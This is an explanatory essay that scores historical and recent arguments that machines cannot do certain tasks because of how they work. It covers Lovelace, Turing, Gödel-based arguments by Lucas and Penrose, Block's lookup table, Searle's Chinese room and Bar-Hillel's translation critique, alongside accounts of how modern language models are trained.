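# The track record of arguments that AI cannot do something because of how it works

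## What these arguments say and how to check them

Since the first electronic computers, people have argued that a machine cannot do some task because it merely follows rules, looks up stored answers, or counts word frequencies. These are deflationary arguments, which claim that a system is merely X and so cannot do Y. Many of the people who made them named the task precisely enough for anyone to check years later whether a machine had done it.

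A recent example is about whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do math. An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes an answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next token. The Learning Agency's *Large language models need help to do math* draws a "fundamental distinction" between predicting the next token and computing a result. Two plus three equals five because one can prove it, regardless of how often the string appears in print. The article therefore concludes that today's models "cannot do math formally without help".

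### The parts of the argument

The mechanism premise describes how the system works, in this case by predicting the next token. The conclusion is that the system cannot do something, in this case mathematics. The conclusion follows only with a bridging premise, which here would be that nothing that works by predicting tokens can calculate. Writers often leave this premise out, perhaps because it seems too obvious to state. The Learning Agency comes closer than most to stating it.

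Some bridging premises are sound. A printed multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 will not give you 13 × 17, because a table gives only the answers that are in it. So this form of argument is acceptable when there is a reason to believe the bridging premise. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring an incapacity from a low-level description without a bridging premise.

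It is hard to find a reason why predicting tokens would prevent a system from doing arithmetic. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that predicting the token after "2 + 2 =" means doing a sum, and that completing a syllogism about Socrates means drawing an inference. A model could have memorised both answers, but there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers and only about 10¹³ tokens in a large model's training text, so a system that predicts the sums of such pairs well must have some method of adding. Experiments are needed to find out whether training gives a model such a method, because the phrase "predicts the next token" does not settle the question.

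Language models have since solved much harder problems. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, under competition-like conditions. That is a gold-medal score, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts. These were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) notes that reasoning models still generate text one token at a time, as ordinary LLMs do. The mechanism premise was therefore still true as a description of how the models produce text, but the bridging premise was false, and so was the sweeping conclusion that a token predictor cannot do mathematics.

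*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes a related point with a thermostat. A thermostat is "just" a strip of metal obeying physical law, yet it responds to temperature in a regular, measurable way. The metal explains how the thermostat responds, but one has to observe the thermostat to find out whether it does.

These arguments are also hard to score because any output, right or wrong, fits the description "it predicted the next token". The description alone therefore doesn't forecast which tasks a model will fail, and Grzankowski and colleagues complain that people apply such explanations after they have seen how the model performed. To make a forecast, an author must add the bridging premise, and those who leave it unstated usually leave the forecast vague too.

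### Behaviour and minds, single machines and whole kinds

A capability claim is about what observers can see a system do, while a mentality claim is about whether the system understands, thinks or means anything, regardless of what it does. People often confuse the two because the word "cannot" appears in both.

The journalist Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that LLMs "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". It is hard to think of a performance that would count against this, because if a model explains a joke or repairs a program, Harper can reply that it has only mimicked understanding. Kelsey Piper, who quotes the line in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, reports that Harper also offers his piece as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will transform employment in the short term. But the effect on employment depends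 on what the systems do, so a claim about whether they understand, even if correct, doesn't settle it. An enthusiast makes the same mistake in reverse by citing a model's gold medal as proof that it understood the problems.

Some claims that AI lacks a mental capacity, such as reasoning, rest on how that capacity is defined. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) compares standard definitions of reasoning with what an LLM computes and concludes that the definitions do not fit. If that is right, "reasoning" is the wrong word for what a model does in an exam, regardless of its score.

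Capability claims also differ in whether they describe an existing machine or predict the limits of all future machines of its kind. *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* states that as of May 2023 no existing AI could reliably solve elementary word problems in mathematics. Because that claim is dated, no later system can make it false. The Star's *Why artificial intelligence often struggles with math* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times story, quotes the computer scientist Kristian Hammond as saying that chatbots have difficulty with maths "because they were never designed to do it". Taken literally, this explains a present weakness, and the article says only that results vary and can be wrong. But a reader could understandably take Hammond's explanation as a forecast, because if the mechanism causes the failure, every later machine with the same mechanism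 should fail too.

These arguments matter more than lists of mistakes because a list goes out of date with the next release, while a sound argument about how a model works would still hold. People have also used such arguments to make large predictions. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, describes how sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus moved from calling LLMs "just next-word predictors" to expecting that further development would soon bring diminishing returns.

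### Verdicts and the rule for scoring

Each case below receives one of four verdicts. An argument is *refuted* if a system of the kind its author named has done what the author said it could not. It is *standing* if no such system has done so yet, though one still might. It is *true of the named system only* if the limit was real for the machine the author examined but not for its successors. It is *not about behaviour* if no observable performance could count against it. The record of what machines have done cannot settle an argument of this last kind, so Harper may still be right about understanding. Where an author makes both a capability claim and a mentality claim in the same work, each gets its own verdict.

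Each argument is scored on its wording as published at the time, not on later paraphrases by opponents or the author. In the example above, the Learning Agency wrote of "today's" models working "without help", which limits the claim to the systems of that time and to what they could do without a calculator or other outside program. As published, the claim is true only of the system it named. The Olympiad result refutes the broader slogan that token predictors cannot do mathematics, but the article did not quite assert that.

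People also use the slogans "stochastic parrot" and "next-token predictor" interchangeably, but Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that they are different charges. Calling a system a parrot denies that it knows what its words mean, while calling it a predictor describes what it does, and a predictor might in principle use words meaningfully.

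The word "kind" in these verdicts is hard to apply because the machines changed a great deal between one argument and the next. Deciding whether a newer machine is of the same kind as an older one requires some idea of how each works.

### From programs to transformers

In the older arguments, a program is a list of instructions that a person wrote, such as "if the passenger is under twelve, charge half fare." The programmer can point to the line responsible for each step. A lookup table has no steps, only a stored answer for each question, like a printed multiplication table. It can't answer a question that isn't in the table.

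A statistical language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. The classic type, the n-gram model, gets them by counting. To estimate how likely "sat" is after "the cat", one divides two counts from a large body of text:

P(sat | the cat) = count(the cat sat) ÷ count(the cat)

If "the cat" occurs 200 times and "the cat sat" 30 times, the estimated probability that "sat" follows "the cat" is 0.15. The weakness of this method is that a phrase that never occurred gets a probability of zero unless the designer adjusts the formula, and most long phrases have never occurred.

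Nobody writes the rules in a neural network. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up, and passes on the result. The weights start out random. After each error, an algorithm shifts them slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and this is repeated an enormous number of times. To handle language, a network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training brings the vectors of related words closer together. In an illustration from Millière and Buckner, "age" ends up near "epoch" and far from "coffee". The network can then apply what it learned from one phrase to a phrase it was not trained on, which simple counting cannot do.

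Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Their central mechanism is attention, which computes a weight for each earlier token and uses those weights to mix information into the current one. This lets the token "it" take in information from the noun it stands for, and gives "bank" different representations in sentences about rivers and loans. Every token passes through the same fixed number of layers. The network then outputs a probability for each token in the model's vocabulary, and software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

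Splitting text into tokens can make similar numbers look different to a model. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, receives "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". Millière and Buckner think this largely explains why LLMs struggled with long sums. If so, part of the problem was how the models received numbers, and a critic who blamed prediction alone was wrong.

### How developers make and use a current model

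*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the process in unusual detail because the team released its data and code along with the models. The largest model has 61 layers and a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens.

Pre-training came first and took most of the computation. The model went through 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, predicting each token from the ones before it. In this type of training, the usual penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. Some of the text was synthetic, and the team's own software produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of such text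 to pre-train its models. A shorter phase, mid-training, kept the same task but used 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including records of AI agents at work.

The task then changed to reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, for instance by querying a search engine, a verifier scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The team trained five specialist versions this way, merged their weights into a single model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from demonstrations of good responses. Other developers order these steps differently. For chatbots, the reward is often a score from a second network, which learns to predict how human workers rank alternative answers to a prompt.

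What a model can do also depends on how it is used after training. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, a series of intermediate steps that it can read back. Each step gives it another pass through its layers and a partial result to build on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then justified that answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly answering "coffee bean".

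LLMs can also use tools. When a model's output contains a request to run a calculation or fetch a web page, the surrounding software carries out the request and inserts the result into the text the model reads next. A model that repeats this cycle to pursue a goal is an AI agent. An LLM with a calculator doesn't need to do the sum itself, so whether an argument holds can depend on whether it includes the words "without help".

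### What "next-token predictor" leaves out

The phrase describes pre-training and mid-training exactly. It also fits supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to predict the text of chosen demonstrations. At every stage it fits the form of the output, because even the finished model emits one token at a time. It leaves out reinforcement learning, where the model has no actual next token to match and can get reward for text that nobody has written before. It also doesn't cover chain of thought or tools.

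People disagree about how much the omissions matter. Piper asked GPT-2, an early model that had only pre-training, who was president in 1880. It continued the sentence with an invented story about a president who resigned under fire. Chatbots answer the question, and Piper concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour we see comes from the later stages of training. A reader commented on the essay that fine-tuning only shifts the predictions and that almost all the information is in the pre-trained model.

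The reader has the better case about where the knowledge comes from. Piper admits that GPT-2 was a very weak model, and the K2 Team credits pre-training with most of its models' knowledge and general language ability. The New Atlantis reports that GPT-4's score on an economics exam fell from 90 percent to 77 percent after reinforcement learning from human feedback. But none of this supports the bridging premise. The fact that a model got its knowledge from predicting text does not show what it can do with that knowledge, and, as *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues, the goal of training need not be the method that the trained system uses.

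In their paper on next-token predictors, Grzankowski and colleagues argue from what things are for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker reworked it for children. They say WD-40 is still a water displacer because its maker never redesigned it for people who use it as a lubricant. Developers do rework LLMs to answer questions and give advice, so LLMs resemble Play-Doh. This seems a fair argument about what to call LLMs, but it cannot show that they answer well.

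Judging one of these arguments requires knowing which kind of system its author meant. A medal-winning model trained with reinforcement learning is a counterexample to a claim about all systems that write one token at a time, but a claim about systems trained only on text prediction has to be tested on one of those systems.

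## Machines that only follow rules: Lovelace, Gödel, lookup tables and the Chinese room

The earliest well-known argument of this kind is about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would take its instructions from punched cards. The English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing it in the 1830s but never finished the machine. Ada Lovelace published notes on the design in 1843, and in the last of them she warned readers against "exaggerated ideas" of its powers. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

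Lovelace explained that the Engine could solve formulas nobody had worked out before, provided that people knew which operations to go through. She hoped it would settle disputes in astronomy, where published values for some 295 coefficients of the moon's motion agreed exactly in only 101 cases. But she thought it had "no power of anticipating" mathematical truths, so people would have to supply the method. The bridging premise is that a machine carrying out specified operations cannot find anything its users don't already know how to find.

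The British mathematician Alan Turing gave two replies in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper also proposed what people now call the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Turing's first reply was that "machines take me by surprise with great frequency," which he put down partly to his own hurried calculations. His point was that someone can know all the rules and still not know what follows from them. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from watching it. This refutes the idea that people who give the orders must already know the results, but it doesn't answer Lovelace's point about methods, since Turing had written the program himself.

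Turing's second reply does answer Lovelace's objection. He suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. The teacher of such a machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and the machine would have methods that nobody had ordered it to use. Turing had little evidence that this would work, and he admitted that his own experiments with a "child machine" had not really succeeded. But his proposal is a fair description of how developers now make LLMs. They write the training algorithm, and training sets the weights. One can still insist that the model only does what its developers ordered, because they wrote the algorithm, but orders in that sense don't limit what the model can find out.

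Lovelace was writing about the Analytical Engine, so her remark is *true of the named system only*. Turing thought it might be false even of the Engine, which was a universal computer and could have imitated a learning machine with enough storage and speed. But nobody in 1843 knew how to write such a program. Turing also quotes a wider variant of her claim, that a machine can "never do anything really new". This is *refuted*, because in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

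Turing also suggested why people believed that machines could never do things like learn from experience, use words properly or have a sense of humour. He noted that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and very short of storage. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

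### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician's advantage

Gödel's theorem seems to offer something better than generalising from old machines, namely a proof that there is something a rule-following machine cannot do. A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that includes ordinary arithmetic, a sentence G with this property:

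G is true if and only if F does not prove G.

Suppose F proved G. Checking a proof is a mechanical task that F can represent in arithmetic, so F would also prove that G has a proof. That amounts to the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher John Lucas used this to argue that minds are not machines. His argument has four steps.

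1. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and of starting assumptions. We can write these down as rules and axioms, so whatever the machine can produce as true is a theorem of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot. The same goes for every other machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

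Adding the machine's Gödel sentence as an axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence. A rule that keeps adding these sentences without end doesn't help either, since a person can take the rule into account and construct another. Turing had already objected that nobody could triumph over all machines at once, and that for any clever person there might be a cleverer machine. Lucas replied that he was trying to show only that a mind is not the same as a given machine, not that it is superior, and that a single difference, however trivial, is enough to show this.

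The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and applied it to the methods mathematicians use to decide what is true. If those methods were an algorithm that mathematicians could know to be sound, they could construct its Gödel sentence and see that it was true, although the algorithm could not prove it. Penrose concluded that mathematical understanding is not an algorithm. The mathematics magazine Plus reports that he attributes this non-algorithmic ability to quantum effects in the brain, which he also considers the source of consciousness and "leaps of inspiration".

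The standard reply is that we do not know that we are consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To assert G outright, one has to know that F is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this type cannot prove its own consistency. So if a mathematician's mind were such a system, the mathematician, like the machine, could prove the conditional but not G.

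Lucas had heard this objection from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people are selective about what they assert and withdraw one side of a contradiction when they notice it. He thought this made it reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency without a formal proof. But he also granted that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense, had turned out to be inconsistent. This seems to me the weak point of step 3, because fixing contradictions after finding them does not show that none remain, and a program can also drop an axiom that has led to a contradiction.

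People can face the same difficulty as the machine. Lucas cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", yet everyone else can see that it is true. The example is usually credited to C. H. Whiteley, who compared Lucas's argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" in his reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962).

Even if the argument worked, it would imply very little about how well machines can do mathematics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that, if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human. But the only missing ability Lucas identified is asserting one contrived sentence per machine. He expected machines to end up "outdoing the performances of human minds" in other respects. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors,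 insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, accordingly found that his argument sets no limit on what intelligent machines can do.

They also pointed out that the argument tacitly assumes a real program behaves like an ideal logician that draws every consequence of its axioms. LLMs make mistakes and contradict themselves, so the statements they produce are not the theorems of a consistent system, and nothing in Gödel's proof prevents an LLM from writing that a particular Gödel sentence is true. The computer running the LLM does follow definite rules, but those rules determine which token comes next, not which statements are true.

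Lucas's capability claim, that a consistent machine cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, is *standing* and will remain so because it follows from a theorem. But it rules out hardly any of the mathematics that people want done. His claim about minds is *not about behaviour*. He wrote that a system which could answer the Gödel question would not be "a machine within the meaning of the act", so no success by a computer could count against this claim.

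Penrose's view is more vulnerable to evidence. If inspiration depends on physics that no computer can reproduce, computers should not find proofs that require inspiration, and the proofs of 2026 count against that. There is also little reason to believe that such physics exists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *My pontificatiest AI podcast ever!* that he sees no evidence of any physical mechanism, in a brain or elsewhere, that reliably solves problems no computer can. Penrose's recent comments on AI, however, have been about minds. Windows Central reports that he cited Gödel's theorem in arguing that AI will not become conscious. That is a mentality claim, and a machine could not refute it by proving theorems.

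### Block's table of conversations

Lovelace and Lucas asked what a rule-following machine could do. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block supposed that such a machine could hold any conversation a person could, and asked whether that would make it intelligent. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever the other person types.

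To build Block's machine, programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and keep those in which the second party's replies are sensible. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them, and so on.

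Such a machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence belongs to the programmers, who thought of every joke in advance. He compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disagrees, arguing that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour and not in its inner workings.

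Nobody could build the table. Block considers an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes 100, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. The same calculation for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of only 100 tokens gives

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ (10⁴·⁷)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁷⁰

entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every atom could store one entry, the table would run out of atoms at texts of about 17 tokens, or roughly a dozen words. Most of these sequences are gibberish, and a table could leave them out. But if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible texts of 100 tokens.

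So no real system that converses well is such a lookup table. An LLM cannot have memorised replies to more than a tiny fraction of the prompts it might receive, just as it cannot have memorised most sums of ten-digit numbers. It has to store patterns that many prompts share and compute most replies from them.

The calculation does not show that the computation is any good. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, kept conversations going with a few tricks for turning the user's words into questions. Block imagines a hybrid of a small lookup table and tricks like these. A critic could still suspect that an LLM stores answers to common questions and uses tricks for the rest. That suspicion is a capability claim, and one can test it by asking the LLM questions unlike any in its training text.

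None of this refutes Block, who replied that his machine need only be logically possible. If a device with no more intelligence than a toaster could converse sensibly, even in an imaginary universe with unlimited storage, then sensible conversation is not the same as intelligence. His argument concerns the nature of intelligence rather than behaviour. It does not show that LLMs lack intelligence, because it applies only to systems that really are tables of stored conversations. Block expected any intelligent machine that people built to have mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and said its intelligence would then be its own.

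### The Chinese room

Block's example leaves open whether a machine that computes its replies might understand them. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that no program could be enough for understanding. He began with programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A person would answer no if asked whether the man ate the hamburger, although that isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could give answers like that because they had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

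Searle imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, and they identify each symbol only by its shape. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the incoming symbols as stories and questions, and his symbols as answers. He supposes that the rules become so good that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. In Searle's terms, the program has syntax (rules about the shapes of symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols mean).

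The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and leave the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply can say that the man would then be running a second system whose understanding he doesn't share. Searle finds that absurd, but whether it is absurd is the point in dispute, and he gives little independent reason to think so.

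Another reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle says the man in the room would just receive more symbols, some of them from the camera. If the program instead simulated every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, Searle says, the man could do the same job by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

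The Chinese room argument is persuasive in large part because we picture a man with a manageable book of rules. If a model has 100 billion weights and uses each of them once per token, a man doing one multiplication a second would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single token. Searle can fairly reply that speed makes no difference to the logic, but such slowness is a reason to distrust our intuitions about what the system would be like. Armstrong and colleagues note that the argument depends on several intuitions of this sort, and that philosophers who don't share them remain unconvinced.

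Searle's argument makes no prediction about performance, whether or not he is right about understanding. He assumes from the start that the answers are perfect, and he repeats the assumption in a later restatement. He says that he has no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, and that two systems could both pass the Turing test although only one of them understood. He doesn't even deny that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. He concludes only that running a program is never sufficient by itself. How well a chatbot answers in Chinese is therefore not evidence for or against his conclusion. The octopus thought experiment of 2020, by contrast, does include predictions about performance, because it names questions that a system would fail.

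### How claims about minds became forecasts

People nevertheless cite these arguments as reasons to expect that AI will fail at something, partly because the term "strong AI" has two meanings. Searle used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it for the claim that someone could in principle build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. A reader who reads that Searle refuted "strong AI", with the encyclopedia's definition in mind, may conclude that human-level performance is impossible.

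Searle's paper also adds to the confusion by mixing the thought experiment with criticism of the AI research of his day. Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from the intuitions around the argument. Two were that programs built from hand-written rules and suggestively named symbols would not succeed, and that philosophical work on the gap between syntax and semantics might help designers. In 2014 they judged both correct, citing the move away from rule-based AI. But rule-based programs might have failed for many reasons, and Searle's room succeeds perfectly by following rules.

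Their third prediction was that, other things being equal, a team building AI from brain-like components would do better than one using ordinary computers. They thought it was too early to judge. Since then, LLMs running on ordinary computer chips have become fluent in conversation, which counts somewhat against the prediction. LLMs are neural networks, but only in software, and Searle had already argued that simulated neurons lack the causal powers of real ones.

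Searle himself gave the clearest example of moving from a claim about minds to a claim about behaviour. In 2014 he reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more capable than people could destroy humanity, and he dismissed the danger. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as writing that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". An article on the Oxford University Press blog quotes him as saying that computers will not intentionally set out to destroy us because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires and motivations". In the article, the mathematician Olle Häggström disputes this reasoning.

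Searle considered the objection that behaviour might be all that matters. He agreed that nobody cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly an aeroplane or win at chess. But he thought a malicious machine was different, because malice has to be real to be a threat. This is hard to accept, because a chess program has no real desire to win and beats people anyway. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, objected that such exchanges depend on people's associations with the word "AI" and barely address what Bostrom claimed.

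If "intentionally" in Searle's statement requires a conscious intention, the statement is again *not about behaviour* and is no reason to expect machines to be safe. If the statement is a forecast that superintelligent computers will not act to destroy humanity, it is *standing*. But the Chinese room cannot support that forecast, because Searle designed the room to behave exactly as if someone inside understood.

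## Computers without common knowledge or a sense of context: Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus

Searle assumed that a program could answer questions in Chinese perfectly. Twenty years earlier, the Israeli philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no program could even translate a simple children's story reliably. He had worked on machine translation himself, and believed that in June 1952 he was the only person in the world doing so more than half-time.

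In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Bar-Hillel imagined a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator has to know which, because other languages usually have different words for the two. English readers choose the enclosure without effort. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

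Bar-Hillel's reason was that readers know roughly how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and this isn't stated in the story. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, thought a machine could work out a word's meaning from enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know what the text leaves out. A program that took "pen" to mean the writing tool whenever "inkstand" appeared nearby would be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen".

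When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He called that "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when needed rather than storing them all.

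This is a good argument against giving a machine a list of facts, but it doesn't rule out a machine that could make inferences, which would need only a finite store. Bar-Hillel granted that such a machine was imaginable and said only that nobody had seriously proposed one. His bridging premise, that no computer could have the knowledge, therefore rested on the state of research in 1960. Yet in the survey that included the argument, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he called it "an almost full-fledged demonstration" that fully automatic translation of high quality was unattainable "altogether".

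### How machines got the knowledge

Bar-Hillel was right about what translation requires. Macklovitch (1995) accepted the point 35 years later, and added that a translator must reason about sizes as well as know them. Bar-Hillel was also right that writing the encyclopedia by hand would not work. The most determined attempt, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, began in 1984 and collected millions of facts and rules, but it did not produce a good general translator.

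His mistake was to assume that somebody would have to supply the facts one by one. He had already mentioned learning as an alternative in *Machine Translation* (1953), where he wrote that accurate automatic translation would need trillions of bits of storage, programs that learn, or both. An LLM with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, and those weights are learned. In the 1960 survey he repeated that he did not believe machines would ever translate consistently well without the ability to learn. But in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) he called speculation about learning machines premature at best, and predicted that the quality of automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

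The translation systems of Bar-Hillel's time combined a dictionary with handwritten rules of grammar. Around 1990, IBM researchers began using texts that existed in two languages, such as the records of the Canadian parliament, to estimate how likely a given English word was to correspond to a given French one. Such systems worked with short stretches of text, so they usually couldn't use a clue from two sentences earlier. Neural networks, which took over from about 2016, represent whole sentences as vectors before translating them. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer and first tested it on translation. LLMs can take in entire documents. They also learn from general text, where predicting the next word often depends on facts about the world. A network that has learned something about the sizes of objects will better predict how a sentence about a piano and a small lift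 continues, so training adjusts the weights to capture such facts without anyone entering them by hand.

Bar-Hillel's standard was the quality of an average qualified translator, who he knew would sometimes make mistakes. We can test his prediction with data from WMT, an annual machine translation contest in which expert raters mark the errors in each translation, including the human reference translations. *REBEAL* (2026) uses these annotations, which cover 21,040 segments for English to German in 2022 alone. It concludes that the human references are no longer the best translations, and that common automatic scoring methods do not detect this change. A careful specialist may still do better than the people who wrote the references. But Bar-Hillel's prediction that computers would never approach qualified translators is *refuted*, while his narrower claim about machines that cannot learn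 is *standing*.

The toy box sentence is a poor test. When Farrell asked for it in Italian, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, translated "pen" as the writing tool, while the translation services Google Translate and DeepL translated it as the enclosure. Farrell doesn't conclude that the translation services have a sense of size, and points out that the sentence is ambiguous even for people, since John might live on a farm and have left his box in a sheep pen. The example is also famous, so it may have been in a system's training data. The pair of sentences about the inkstand would be harder to get right by luck.

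Modern systems have made mistakes of this sort. An article in Communications of the ACM compared DeepL's translations of a German text about slide rules from three years. In words like *Rechenstab* (slide rule), the first part refers to calculating, but *Rechen* by itself means a rake. The 2020 version had "slide rules, discs and rollers", while the 2023 version had "rake rods, discs and rake rollers". The computer scientist Ernest Davis has kept a collection of such failures since 2016, *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*. He warns that it is not a benchmark, because he picked sentences that one system got wrong. Both sources stop in 2023, so they don't show how common these errors are now.

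Fluent translations make the remaining errors harder to notice. Bar-Hillel foresaw this in his 1960 survey, warning against output "of low quality in a misleading and soothing disguise". He preferred a clumsy translation that left the doubtful choices to a human editor. Someone who can't read the original still can't easily tell when a smooth sentence is wrong, which is a reason to have a person check a contract or a medical leaflet.

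### What Dreyfus thought digital computers left out

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used Bar-Hillel's example in a much broader argument. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, he reviewed research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He found that early successes had mostly given way to stagnation. He thought this was because people process information in three ways that digital computers cannot.

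Dreyfus described fringe consciousness, which is awareness of things outside the focus of attention, like a ticking clock that one notices only when it stops. He quoted a chess player thinking aloud, who simply noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended and only then started to work through possible moves. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". He thought the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece in turn, because people seem to consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move.

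Another was essence/accident discrimination, the ability to tell what matters in a problem from what doesn't. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the founders of AI, had written a program that planned solutions to logic problems by concentrating on the important operations. But they had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones themselves. Dreyfus objected that the programmers had done the part that required insight before the program ran.

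The last was ambiguity tolerance, the ability to make a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means close by to a child in a crowd, but could mean a mile away to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Dreyfus thought people combine all three abilities when they recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by its resemblance to a typical one, without checking a list of features.

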